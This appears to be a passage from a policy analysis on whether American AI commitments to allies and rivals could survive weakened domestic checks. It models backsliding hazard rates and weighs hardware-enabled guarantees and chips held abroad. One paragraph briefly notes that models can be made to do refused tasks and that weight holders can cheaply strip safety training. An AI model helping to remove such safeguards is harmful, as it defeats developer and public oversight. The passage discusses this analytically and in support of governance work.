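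In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department group to sue states. It also required the FTC's chairman to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. Trump gave this supposedly independent agency instructions six months before the Supreme Court confirmed that he could dismiss its members.

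An executive order cannot cancel a state law; for that, a court has to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. By June the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). In November the department announced a new task force that takes over an earlier group's work. If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI investigation or settle a case (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

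Congress could override the state laws itself, and the administration proposed this in 2026. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily suspend some of them. Legislators have been wary of overriding state laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write many of the Accord's principles into law, including risk management and outside evaluation.

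A foreign government cannot use these state laws to enforce an American promise, and the laws do not bind the US armed forces. They may still give that government information, since a company's published safety plan or a warning from a protected employee might be its first sign that American AI policy has changed in practice.

### Flexible oversight or a statute

The administration's case for light oversight rests mainly on speed. AI models change within months, so a statute built around today's tests could soon guard against the wrong dangers. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and he rejects a coordinated slowdown. The White House also argues that heavy regulation would stifle the industry. Some economists would add that large companies can bear the cost of complicated rules better than small ones. But smaller companies' complaints about the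 private rulebook show that informal arrangements can also favour the largest companies.

According to the Hindustan Times, Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The Force lacks the legal powers that both bodies have to inspect and punish firms.

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, told CNN that the Force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority. Don Beyer, another House Democrat and co-chair of the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, made a similar complaint about the June order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants regulation that covers every American frontier company. A statute would apply to companies that refuse to volunteer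 and stay in force after a change of president.

The critics are right about durability, but a statute would not necessarily restrain the president. If a commission enforced it, the president could probably dismiss the members. If the statute overrode state laws, it might leave fewer independent enforcers than there are now. It would be a stronger check if it let states and injured companies sue, or required officials to report to Congress before cutting off an ally's access.

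### What a foreign government could rely on today

An ally could rely most on ordinary contracts. If its health ministry had bought computing capacity from an American company, the ministry could sue if the company failed to deliver, and the company would want to deliver to keep its other foreign customers. But export controls or priority orders could give the company a legal excuse, so the ally would be relying on the president not to use powers he already has.

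A foreign government could also rely on some American judges to apply a clear statute against the president, sometimes quickly. Judge Lin first blocked the designation challenged in California 17 days after Anthropic sued. But Anthropic could cite a specific law and prove obvious losses. A foreign government would have no comparable basis for a lawsuit in the June order, the Accord, Executive Order 14434 or the Force.

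A rival such as China has less to rely on. No American AI law forbids the president to use AI against China's nuclear command network. The closest thing China has to a promise is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that statement does not cover such an attack and came from a previous president. China has much better reason to believe the administration's stated aim of staying ahead in AI, because Trump and his officials want to achieve it and don't need a check to hold them to it.

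## How likely are checks to fail before or during a decisive AI lead?

No state has yet held a decisive AI lead, so there is no record of how often domestic checks survive one. But political scientists have counted how often democracies decline, collapse and recover. These counts give rough hazard rates, meaning the chance per year that an event happens if it has not happened yet. Published rates range from about one in forty per year to less than one in a thousand, mainly because researchers have counted different events.

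### How often democracies decline, collapse and recover

Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, examined the world's democracies from 1900 to 2019. They count a decline when a country's score on V-Dem's electoral index, which runs from 0 to 1, starts to slip and eventually drops by at least 0.10. Among democracies not already declining, they found 96 declines in 4,374 country-years (one country observed for one year), or 2.2 percent a year. The rate was 1.7 percent up to 1992 and 2.7 percent after that.

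By the end of 2019, 84 of those declines had ended. Only 19 (23 percent) stopped before the country became an autocracy, a category that includes governments that hold elections under rigged conditions. There were 65 breakdowns in a combined 451 years of decline, so a declining democracy had about a 14 percent chance of breaking down in any one year.

Brownlee and Miao are much more optimistic in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimate that an electoral democracy with an income of $1,000 per head has a slightly better than one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. The chance rises to 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000, excluding oil income. The last figure implies a risk of breakdown of about 0.15 percent a year. They also found that democracy declined substantially in thirty countries between 2000 and 2019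 but did not break down in 22 of them.

In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman used past breakdowns to model how the risk of a democracy failing varies with a country's income, growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and neighbours. The yearly chance of an American breakdown was 0.04 percent using the Polity dataset and 0.07 percent using V-Dem's. The chance of losing Freedom House's "free" rating, a milder event, was 0.6 percent. In the estimates based on Polity, Germany's risk in 1932 was 115 times the American risk, and no democracy had ever failed with a risk as low as America's in 2018. The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), still calls the risk "extremely low".

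Recoveries are common too. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, found 98 declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022 that soon led to a substantial improvement, for instance because citizens organised against the government responsible. About 48 percent of all declines were followed by such a recovery, as were 70 percent of those in the last thirty years.

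Those figures include autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed. Among declines that began in democracies, 46 percent reversed, on average within five years of starting, according to a policy brief from V-Dem. In all of these cases, democracy had broken down before the reversal. Another 11 percent stopped before democracy broke down, according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of the brief on a European Union website.

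### Why the estimates differ

Boese and colleagues count Hungary under Viktor Orbán as a democratic breakdown, while Brownlee and Miao count it as a case where democracy survived. Both teams use V-Dem's electoral index to detect declines, and both require a fall of about 0.10. But Boese and colleagues also use V-Dem's data to decide when a democracy has ended, and V-Dem had reclassified Hungary as an autocracy. Brownlee and Miao use a dataset with a narrower criterion, whether elections are competitive, and Hungary still met it.

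The two teams also treat unfinished declines differently. Brownlee and Miao counted every country whose democracy was still standing in 2019 as a survivor, including the United States. The political scientist Yascha Mounk objected in *The Danger Is Real* (2022) that this assumes what they set out to prove, because people were worried about exactly those countries whose decline had not finished. Boese and colleagues set aside twelve unfinished declines. Counting all twelve as survivals would raise their survival rate since 1993 to 39 percent, still far below the 73 percent that Brownlee and Miao's count implies. Most of the gap therefore comes from how each team defines a breakdown and which years it covers.

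In *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao replied that their critics generally agreed that wealthy democracies endure. Events since then have partly supported this view. Voters removed the governments of Brazil, Poland and Hungary, all of which Mounk had listed as premature successes. But Mounk had also warned that the United States had not overcome the causes of its decline. V-Dem's experts marked the country down sharply in 2025, so his warning looks right.

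None of these estimates measures whether checks on the executive hold, which is what a foreign government most needs to know. V-Dem's electoral index leaves out whether courts and legislatures can restrain the executive, and a president could dismiss every inspector general without changing the index much. The 2.7 percent annual rate therefore probably understates how often checks weaken. Breakdown rates understate it much more, since a country can lose most of the checks that protect foreigners and still hold competitive elections. In Hungary, for example, the opposition won the 2026 election sixteen years after Orbán began to capture the courts.

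### How well the estimates fit the United States

Treisman's model is good at identifying vulnerable countries. He fitted it to data up to 2017 and used it to list the twenty electoral democracies and twenty liberal democracies most at risk in 2019 and 2020. The first list included four of the seven electoral democracies that then failed, and the second included all four liberal democracies that lost that status.

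Any such model has difficulty estimating the risk for the United States, which lies outside the range of past failures. Leaving out foreign occupations, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 per head, or after more than 52 years. In 2018, American income was $55,000 per head, and the country had been a democracy for 218 years by Polity's count. The model can be used to show that failure is rare among countries of this kind, but without any such failures in the data, it can't show whether the yearly risk is one in a hundred or one in two thousand.

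Treisman was also estimating the risk of a breakdown. According to Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of a talk he gave, he thought a loss of quality in American democracy "still quite plausible". V-Dem has since recorded such a loss. Its *Democracy Report 2026*, by Nord and colleagues, does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years.

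Wealth may protect a democracy less once a decline is under way. Boese and colleagues find that richer democracies are less likely to start declining but no more likely to survive a decline that has started. They also find that democracies with strong courts are both less likely to start declining and more likely to survive a decline. In Brownlee and Miao's model, however, wealth is the best predictor of survival. So few rich democracies have declined that neither side has much evidence about a country like the United States.

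American democracy has also been less stable than its recent record suggests. Treisman's method puts the yearly risk as high as one in 25 at several points in the nineteenth century, around the Civil War and in the decades after it. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that older theories rooted in history would have pointed to the danger to American democracy that newer ones missed.

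A rate of 2 to 5 percent a year seems reasonable for the failure of checks in a country like the United States. The low end is close to the average for all democracies, and the high end reflects recent events. The *Democracy Report 2026* identified ten newly declining countries in 2025, nearly 6 percent of the 179 that V-Dem scores, although that count is not limited to democracies. V-Dem's score for the United States has also dropped sharply twice in the past decade. For a complete breakdown of American democracy, a rate well under 1 percent a year is easier to defend.

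### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, with rates chosen for simplicity. Suppose that checks are either strong or weak. Strong checks fail at a rate $h$ of 0.05 a year, and weak checks recover at a rate $r$ of 0.10 a year. Let $W$ be the chance that checks are weak at time $t$, measured in years. Failures add to it and recoveries subtract from it:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = h(1-W) - rW.$$

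If checks are strong at the start, the chance that they are weak after $t$ years is

$$W_S(t) = \frac{h}{h+r}\left(1 - e^{-(h+r)t}\right).$$

After five years this is about 18 percent. If checks are weak at the start, the chance that they are weak after $t$ years is

$$W_W(t) = \frac{h}{h+r} + \frac{r}{h+r}\,e^{-(h+r)t},$$

which is about 65 percent after five years. That includes a small chance that they recovered and then failed again.

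The chance that checks which start out strong will have been weak at some point is

$$E(t) = 1 - e^{-ht},$$

or about 22 percent over five years. It is higher than 18 percent because some checks fail and recover before the five years are up.

The table repeats the calculation with published failure rates. It keeps the recovery rate $r$ at 0.10, which the research on reversals roughly supports. If half of all declines reversed within five years, $r$ would be about 0.14, and if that took ten years, about 0.07.

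| Source of the failure rate | $h$ per year | Strong now, weak in 5 years | Strong now, weak at some point within 5 years | Weak now, weak in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.05 | 18% | 22% | 65% |
| Boese and colleagues, declines since 1993 | 0.027 | 10% | 13% | 63% |
| Treisman, US losing its "free" rating | 0.006 | 2% | 3% | 61% |
| Treisman, US breakdown by V-Dem's measure | 0.0007 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 61% |

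The failure rate matters a great deal if checks are strong now, but if they are already weak, the answer depends almost entirely on how quickly they recover. With the failure rate $h$ at 0.05, the 65 percent becomes 55 percent if the recovery rate $r$ is 0.14 and 74 percent if it is 0.07. A foreign government that thinks American checks have already weakened should therefore study how such checks recover, because the debate between optimists and pessimists about rich democracies is of limited use to it.

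Checks also recover at different rates. An election can revive congressional investigations within months. But the president's power to dismiss trade commissioners rests on a constitutional ruling that will probably stand for years, so the recovery rate for the commissioners' independence is close to zero over five years.

The model leaves out the fact that real checks can be partly weakened and often fail together. It also assumes that a country that has recovered is as safe as one that never declined, but nearly 90 percent of the countries that have gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 did not keep their regained level of democracy for five years. If each of those lapses counted as a failure of checks, the failure rate after a recovery would be about 0.46 a year, nine times the rate in the illustration.

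### When a single lapse is enough

The chance that checks are weak on a given date is a sensible measure for promises that a government can break and then start keeping again. If a president withholds an ally's computing capacity for a year and the next Congress restores it, the ally has lost a year's use of it.

Some breaches cannot be undone. If a government disables a rival's nuclear command network while the checks are weak, restoring those checks two years later does not help the rival. The rival should care about the chance that checks are weak at some point, because a leader who wants to break the promise needs only one opportunity. An ally that gave up its own laboratories is in a similar position if losing access to the other country's AI for a few years would leave it permanently behind.

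A lapse before the lead arrives is less dangerous, since the leader does not yet have the power that the promise was meant to restrain. What matters then is whether the checks are weak when the lead begins, and whether they fail while it lasts. For a lead that begins after $T$ years and lasts $L$ years, the chance that checks are weak at some point during the lead is

$$W(T) + \bigl(1 - W(T)\bigr)\left(1 - e^{-hL}\right).$$

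If the lead starts in five years and lasts five years, a country whose checks are strong today has about a 36 percent chance of weak checks at some point during its lead, at the illustrative rates. With Boese and colleagues' rate of decline, the chance is 21 percent. A country whose checks are weak today has a 73 percent chance at the illustrative rates. A shorter lead is safer, and if rivals caught up within a year, the 36 percent would fall to 22 percent.

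These are estimates of how likely the checks are to be weak. A broken promise is less likely, because a leader also has to want to break it. Losing the checks matters only if strong ones would have stopped the leader, and an institution that can only punish might not have stopped a leader when the stakes were very high.

### How long until a lead?

The answer also depends on when the lead arrives, and forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026). In July, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. The institute sets a high bar for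 AGI, requiring AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These give a range of plausible windows, but none is a forecast of a decisive lead. Several countries might reach the same level within months of each other, or a lead might take years to build after AGI arrives. The table uses the illustrative rates and counts from November 2026.

| Window ends | Strong now, weak at the end | Strong now, weak at some point | Weak now, weak at the end | US presidential elections in between |
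|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 6% | 6% | 88% | 0 |
| October 2032 | 20% | 26% | 60% | 1 |
| 2050 | 32% | 70% | 35% | 6 |

At Boese and colleagues' rate of decline, the chance that strong checks become weak at some point is 4 percent by March 2028, 15 percent by October 2032 and 48 percent by 2050.

On the fast forecast, the present condition of American checks matters far more than any base rate, because there is too little time for much to change. The assumption of constant rates is also least realistic on this forecast, because American presidents take office on fixed dates, the next in January 2029. A lead that arrived in March 2028 would come during the current president's term, and the only electoral change before then would be the new Congress. A lead in October 2032 would come near the end of the next president's term, so the 2028 election would matter more than an average rate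 from a century of other countries' experience.

### Could an AI race weaken the checks?

The calculations so far treat politics and AI as separate, but an AI race could itself make checks more likely to fail. A government that believes it is close to gaining or losing a decisive lead has reasons to claim emergency powers, keep secrets and treat opposition as aiding the enemy.

The best numerical evidence concerns emergency powers. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If an AI race kept a country in a state of emergency for five years, and the emergency caused the whole difference, the illustrative failure rate would rise from 0.05 to about 0.08 a year. The chance that strong checks failed during those five years would rise from 22 to 33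 percent, or from 13 to 19 percent with Boese and colleagues' rate.

The true effect is probably smaller, because a leader who already means to weaken the courts has more reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney regard an emergency as a possible symptom of democratic decline as well as something that worsens it. After Trump declared an emergency in his first term, they wrote in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that the declaration created real risks, but that the resistance to it was a sign that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's.

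The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how governments in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey weakened democracy using formal emergency powers, other laws that gave them much the same powers, and talk of emergency that made unusual measures seem necessary. The study covers countries chosen because their democracies had declined, so it cannot show how often emergencies do harm, and the institute notes that many democracies have survived emergencies intact.

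Checks on executive power held in South Korea. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated. The attempt failed within a night, and Yoon later lost office. The people who stopped him could see what he was doing and had a few hours to act. A secret order to use an AI system would have been much harder for them to stop.

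An AI race might do more lasting damage than an ordinary emergency because it has no obvious end. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a brief on Covid-19, notes that leaders often keep emergency measures after the situation has improved. Citizens can see when an epidemic has passed or a war has ended, but nobody would announce that a rival had stopped trying to catch up. A government in the lead could therefore always argue that it needed its special powers to stay there.

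Secrecy weakens checks without any declaration. A government has good reason to hide its most advanced AI from foreign spies, but secrecy rules also keep information from legislators, judges and journalists. Legislators and judges then keep their legal powers but are less likely to learn of anything they should stop. The D.C. Circuit has already given the government more latitude in wartime, citing the fighting with Iran when it refused to suspend the measure against Anthropic.

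But conflict does not always favour the executive. The Iran war was unpopular, and the president's party lost both houses of Congress during it. England's Parliament gained control over borrowing in 1693 because the Crown needed money for a war. A president in an AI race has less need to bargain with Congress for money, because private companies pay for most of the development. He would need Congress more if the government had to build or buy the systems itself.

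Economic growth might offset some of the danger. In Treisman's model, each extra percentage point of growth is associated with a 6 to 8 percent lower yearly risk of democratic breakdown on most of his measures, so five extra points from AI would go with a risk about a quarter to a third lower. But growth could also make a leader so popular that voters let him entrench himself, which Luo and Przeworski call "populism". Nobody has tested the comparison, but if the money came from a few companies that the government could easily tax, its effect might be more like that of oil revenue, which is associated with a higher risk in some of Treisman's results.

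### Time to repair

If a decisive AI lead comes later, checks have more time to fail, but voters also have more chances to repair them. At the illustrative rates, a country whose checks are weak today has an 88 percent chance of weak checks in March 2028 and a 35 percent chance in 2050. Someone who thinks American checks have already weakened therefore has a reason to prefer a later lead. If American checks are still strong, the same delay raises the chance of weak checks from 6 percent to 32 percent.

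Nord and colleagues' work on reversals supports the hopeful case, since 93 percent of the turnarounds they found returned a country to about its earlier level of democracy or a higher one. But recovery may come too late for anyone who relied on a promise in the meantime, because 39 of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies included a period of autocracy first. The turn came about five years after the decline began, and restoring the institutions takes longer.

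American elections give the United States a better chance than most of those 39 countries had of recovering without a breakdown. The president lost his majority in Congress in the 2026 midterms, less than two years into his term. If the lead is six or more years away, a new president could reopen inspectors' offices, restore protections for officials and ask Congress to write them into law. But a new president would not have to do this, and the longer a race continues, the easier it becomes to argue that the repairs should wait.

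## Which commitments could survive weaker checks?

If checks on a president may be weak when a promise falls due, foreign governments will want commitments that a president cannot easily cancel. Patell and Guest survey the options for promises to rivals. They study a strategy called restraint, in which the United States shows that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival even if it easily could. They think restraint could serve American interests, because a preventive war with a near-equal rival would badly damage the United States even if it won. They note that during the Cold War, American planners sometimes chose nuclear forces that kept the standoff stable over forces better suited to winning a war.

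### Four ways to pay for trust

A government can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these costs by when the government incurs them and whether its later conduct changes them.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the bill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would disgrace a leader who broke it |
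| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets some or all of the cost back | A deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the promise |

Sunk costs work badly here because an aggressive government would pay them too. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 in a war, and an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting the state's lead. A restrained government doesn't want to exploit the lead, so it would spend at most 20 on a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive government would spend up to 120, because the signal would let it avoid the war and gain the 100. Any signal expensive enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Instalment costs have the same defect, since the state must pay the upkeep however it behaves. Patell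 and Guest see one use for such spending, because voters may resent a broken promise more if the country has already spent heavily on it.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they increase the penalty for breaking the promise. In Patell and Guest's main version of the game, both kinds of government then make the promise and keep it. The rival learns nothing about the leader's character, but it doesn't need to if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation. A reducible cost has a further advantage when domestic checks are weak, because a third party already holds the deposit, so nobody has to persuade voters or legislators to punish the leader.

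### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee would make it very hard or impossible for a state to break its promise. It might therefore hold even when the gain from breaking the promise is too large for any punishment to deter a leader. The state could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that are trained to refuse such work no matter who asks.

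Nobody can yet reliably build lasting limits into a model. Users often get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training. A model with no obvious military ability could still help invent a technology that an army then uses without AI, or help build a successor that has no limits. Developers might try to make each generation pass its limits on to the next, but they also need to be able to correct a model whose aims are wrong, and the same technique would let someone lock in malicious aims.

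Even a perfect guarantee would reassure a rival only if the rival could check it. The rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about have these limits and that no other systems exist.

### How certain the lead looks

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible when a rival is sure that the United States alone will gain a decisive lead and would want to use it. Making it credible might then require both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They find this easier under conditions they consider more realistic, in which the rival doubts that such a lead is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it.

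In the earlier example, a rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from domination. If the lead has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the rival waits as long as it puts the chance of exploitation at 40 percent or less. If new evidence made the lead 90 percent likely, that limit would drop to about 22 percent. Reassurance that works several years before the lead may therefore fail as the lead becomes more likely, and it will fail sooner if American checks have weakened in the meantime.

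Measures that keep America's AI lead over China small would also reassure China, whoever was president. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on superintelligent AI, no single threshold gives one country supremacy, and China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI stays nearly as good as America's.

### Measures that stay in the president's hands

Most measures the United States could soon adopt depend on the president and the people around him. Regular diplomacy can show a rival that American aims have not changed, but private assurances are easy to give. The president could appoint people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, but could also dismiss them. Foreign governments would struggle to predict how even a cautious official would behave with unprecedented power.

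Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Internal rules could require an audit whenever officials remove a safeguard, restrict access to the version without it, and make any change to the specification public. But whoever issues such rules can usually withdraw them. Other suppliers also have reason to avoid limits that the government has not requested, because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to lift its restrictions on how the department could use Claude.

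Special access programmes protect the Defense Department's most sensitive secrets, and they would probably cover new weapons that AI had helped to design. The defense secretary can exempt a programme from normal reporting, so that only a few senior members and staff of the congressional committees hear about it. Patell and Guest propose ending these exemptions for AI-derived weapons, by law if necessary, but warn that the change might suggest such weapons were on the way. A rival would also have no direct way to tell whether the department was complying, because the committees would be briefed in secret.

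Members of Congress introduced bills in 2014, 2021 and 2023 to revise or replace the 1973 war powers law and give Congress a larger part in decisions about war, but none became law. The 2014 bill would have required consultation with Congress on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An AI attack that took an hour and used no soldiers would arguably not have been covered. A definition based on the damage to the target would cover such attacks better.

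For covert action, Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline for reports that presidents may now make "in a timely fashion". They would also remove the rule that lets a president keep the full intelligence committees uninformed beyond 180 days, and require presidents to notify the armed services and foreign affairs committees of operations that might amount to a use of force. These changes would make someone more likely to discover a breach, but none would give Congress a veto.

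More ambitious reforms would require Congress's approval before a first strike, but they would work only if the president obeyed them. On 23 July 2026, a month after both houses voted to end the Iran war, the House passed a second resolution by 214 votes to 208, and a similar measure in the Senate failed by 47 to 49 (Michigan Public, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then said he would propose suing the administration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A new statute would give such a lawsuit a firmer basis than a resolution without legal force, but the president could veto the statute.

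### Measures that other states partly control

Limits built into AI chips would be harder for a president to cancel. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would accompany each chip and report or restrict what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses using these processors to temporarily limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The processors might take several years to develop.

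If the processors built into chips only report, a leader can stop the reports at any time, and other states can do little except retaliate. States could instead have the processors enforce rules, and accept new rules only when all or most members had signed the change with a cryptographic key. A president who wanted to remove a limit would then need signatures from other states. He could still evade the limit by having companies make chips without the processor, but no country now has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and other states would have time to react.

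Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable than enforced rules. A state that secretly found a flaw in the processors could free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign the repair, leaving everyone else bound. If states can stop reporting, the victim of a breach can respond at once. Their argument concerns rivalry between states, though. Weak domestic checks are a reason to favour enforced rules, because reporting lasts only as long as each leader wants it to.

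They also distinguish two things that states might guarantee. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading state keep its lead but forbids it to develop or deploy technology that threatens others, such as a way to defeat their nuclear forces. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping computing power, sharing the best models, or letting each bloc disable much of the other's AI hardware. Leading states would much prefer the first, but the second depends less on who governs, because a leader without a large advantage has less to exploit.

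Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that the limits were real, that the United States had few ordinary weapons left, and that nobody could trick the system with a fake attack. A simpler version would disable a missile once it entered a certain country's airspace. Locks on nuclear weapons offer some precedent, but they stop unauthorised individuals, not the state itself. Shields could also frighten a rival, because a country that could stop the rival's missiles could more safely attack it by other means.

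Under automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would lock or destroy American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, seven years after the United States left the deal. The sanctions returned the next month over Russian and Chinese objections. An automatic penalty can therefore outlast one democracy's withdrawal, although Iran was much weaker than a state with a decisive AI lead would be.

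The table compares the main measures, assuming that states had managed to put them in place.

| Measure | Who could cancel or evade it | How fast | Would other states see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained appointees | The president | Days | Yes, for public posts |
| Internal rules on using AI | The president or defense secretary | A day | Only if officials publish the changes |
| Oversight of secret programmes | The defense secretary, by withholding reports | At once | Probably not |
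| War-powers law | Congress by repeal, or the president by ignoring it | Months for repeal, hours to ignore it | Perhaps only after an attack |
| AI chips held abroad | The president, by sending no more or by retaking them | Years, or hours by force | Yes |
| Enforced hardware limits | A state that makes unrestricted chips or finds a flaw | Years, or much less with a flaw | Probably for new chips, perhaps not for a flaw |
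| Defence-only weapons | A state that builds ordinary weapons as well | Months or years | With difficulty |
| Shared ownership or control | A member that withdraws or seizes facilities on its territory | Days | Yes |

### AI chips in another country

Patell and Guest's most practical form of deposit is a stock of AI chips. The United States would place chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. It could leave them there indefinitely, whereas if the deposit were money that the holder had to return on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date and then attack.

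Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing capacity, 40 of them in a host country abroad, and its rival has 50. If the United States attacked the rival and the host destroyed the chips, American capacity would fall to 60 and the American lead would shrink from 50 units to 10. If the host gave the chips to the rival, the rival would have 90. That would be a harsher penalty, but it would tempt the rival to fake evidence of an attack, so an agreement to destroy the chips seems safer.

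A much stronger United States might retake the chips by force or disable the host's means of destroying them. Suppose it would gain 100 from breaking its promise and lose 120 if the host acted in time. The promise holds only if the host has at least an 83 percent chance of acting in time. If American AI reduced that chance to 50 percent, the expected loss would be 60, less than the gain of 100, and the promise would fail. Patell and Guest note that the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Dividing the chips among several hosts would make such an attack harder still, and would protect the United States if one host's government became hostile or unreliable.

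A government whose chips were seized could also replace them. About 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A government with first claim on TSMC's output could rebuild its stock sooner than one that had to compete for it. How much a seizure hurts therefore depends partly on the government's access to chips from Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its plants.

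A president could weaken the arrangement without touching the chips abroad. If American capacity doubled every year and all the new chips stayed at home, the share abroad would fall from 40 percent to 20 percent after one year and 10 percent after two. Other states would probably notice, but that would not restore the share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips by their identifiers as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. Very large sites, with the equivalent of more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, are hard to hide, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

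A president might also keep the chips from ever being sent. Private companies own most of them, but a president could refuse export licences, give domestic orders priority or cite an emergency. Congress could require the shipments by law, but officials might delay them, as they delayed foreign aid until the money lapsed. A stronger law would forbid companies from opening large new data centres at home until they had installed a matching share abroad, because the companies would then lobby for the licences. Domestic checks matter much less once the host has the chips.

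### Binding early and sharing in instalments

Such arrangements are easiest to make before a state gains the lead, as the English Crown's bargain over borrowing suggests. Aarne and Petrie expect states that are falling behind to press for limits while they still have military and economic leverage. Agreeing early also leaves time to ship chips and test inspections while domestic checks can still enforce the terms. But few governments will accept heavy limits to prevent a lead they may never have.

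A state that promises to share benefits can start at once, in instalments. Suppose an ally agrees to close its own AI laboratories in return for computing capacity worth 100. If it closes them all first, it could end up with neither laboratories nor capacity. If it receives ten deliveries of 10 and closes a tenth of its laboratories after each one, it will always have received capacity for the laboratories it has closed. Unlike Quek's instalment costs, these deliveries leave the ally with something of its own. They work badly if the capacity only becomes valuable once all of it has arrived, and the leading state may stop delivering once it no longer needs the ally.

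What the ally receives matters as much as the schedule. A company or government can cut off remote access to a model in minutes, but chips on the ally's own territory, and models installed on them, are harder to take back. Aarne and Petrie think their security processors could let a state share a model irrevocably while keeping the recipient from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The ally could then use the model in private, though the model would gradually become outdated without updates.

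A statute can protect this kind of sharing better than an executive pledge, which the next president can withdraw on their first day in office. The most useful statute would complete the transfer quickly, for example by paying several years' money into a fund that the ally controls, since a president can let yearly payments lapse. Congress could also let foreign buyers sue in American courts, so that enforcement would not depend on a regulator the president can dismiss.

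### Commitments by several democracies

A commitment that several democracies share can survive democratic erosion in one of them, but this depends largely on the voting rules. Suppose three countries with strong checks each have an 18 percent chance of having weak ones in five years, based on the illustrative rates used earlier. If these outcomes are independent, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one country will have weak checks, a 9 percent chance that at least two will, and a 0.6 percent chance that all three will.

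If the three jointly controlled a powerful AI system and had to agree unanimously before using it for an attack, one healthy democracy could block the attack. Unanimity would be a bad rule for sharing benefits, because one member whose democracy had eroded could block every delivery. Deliveries should continue unless a majority votes to stop them.

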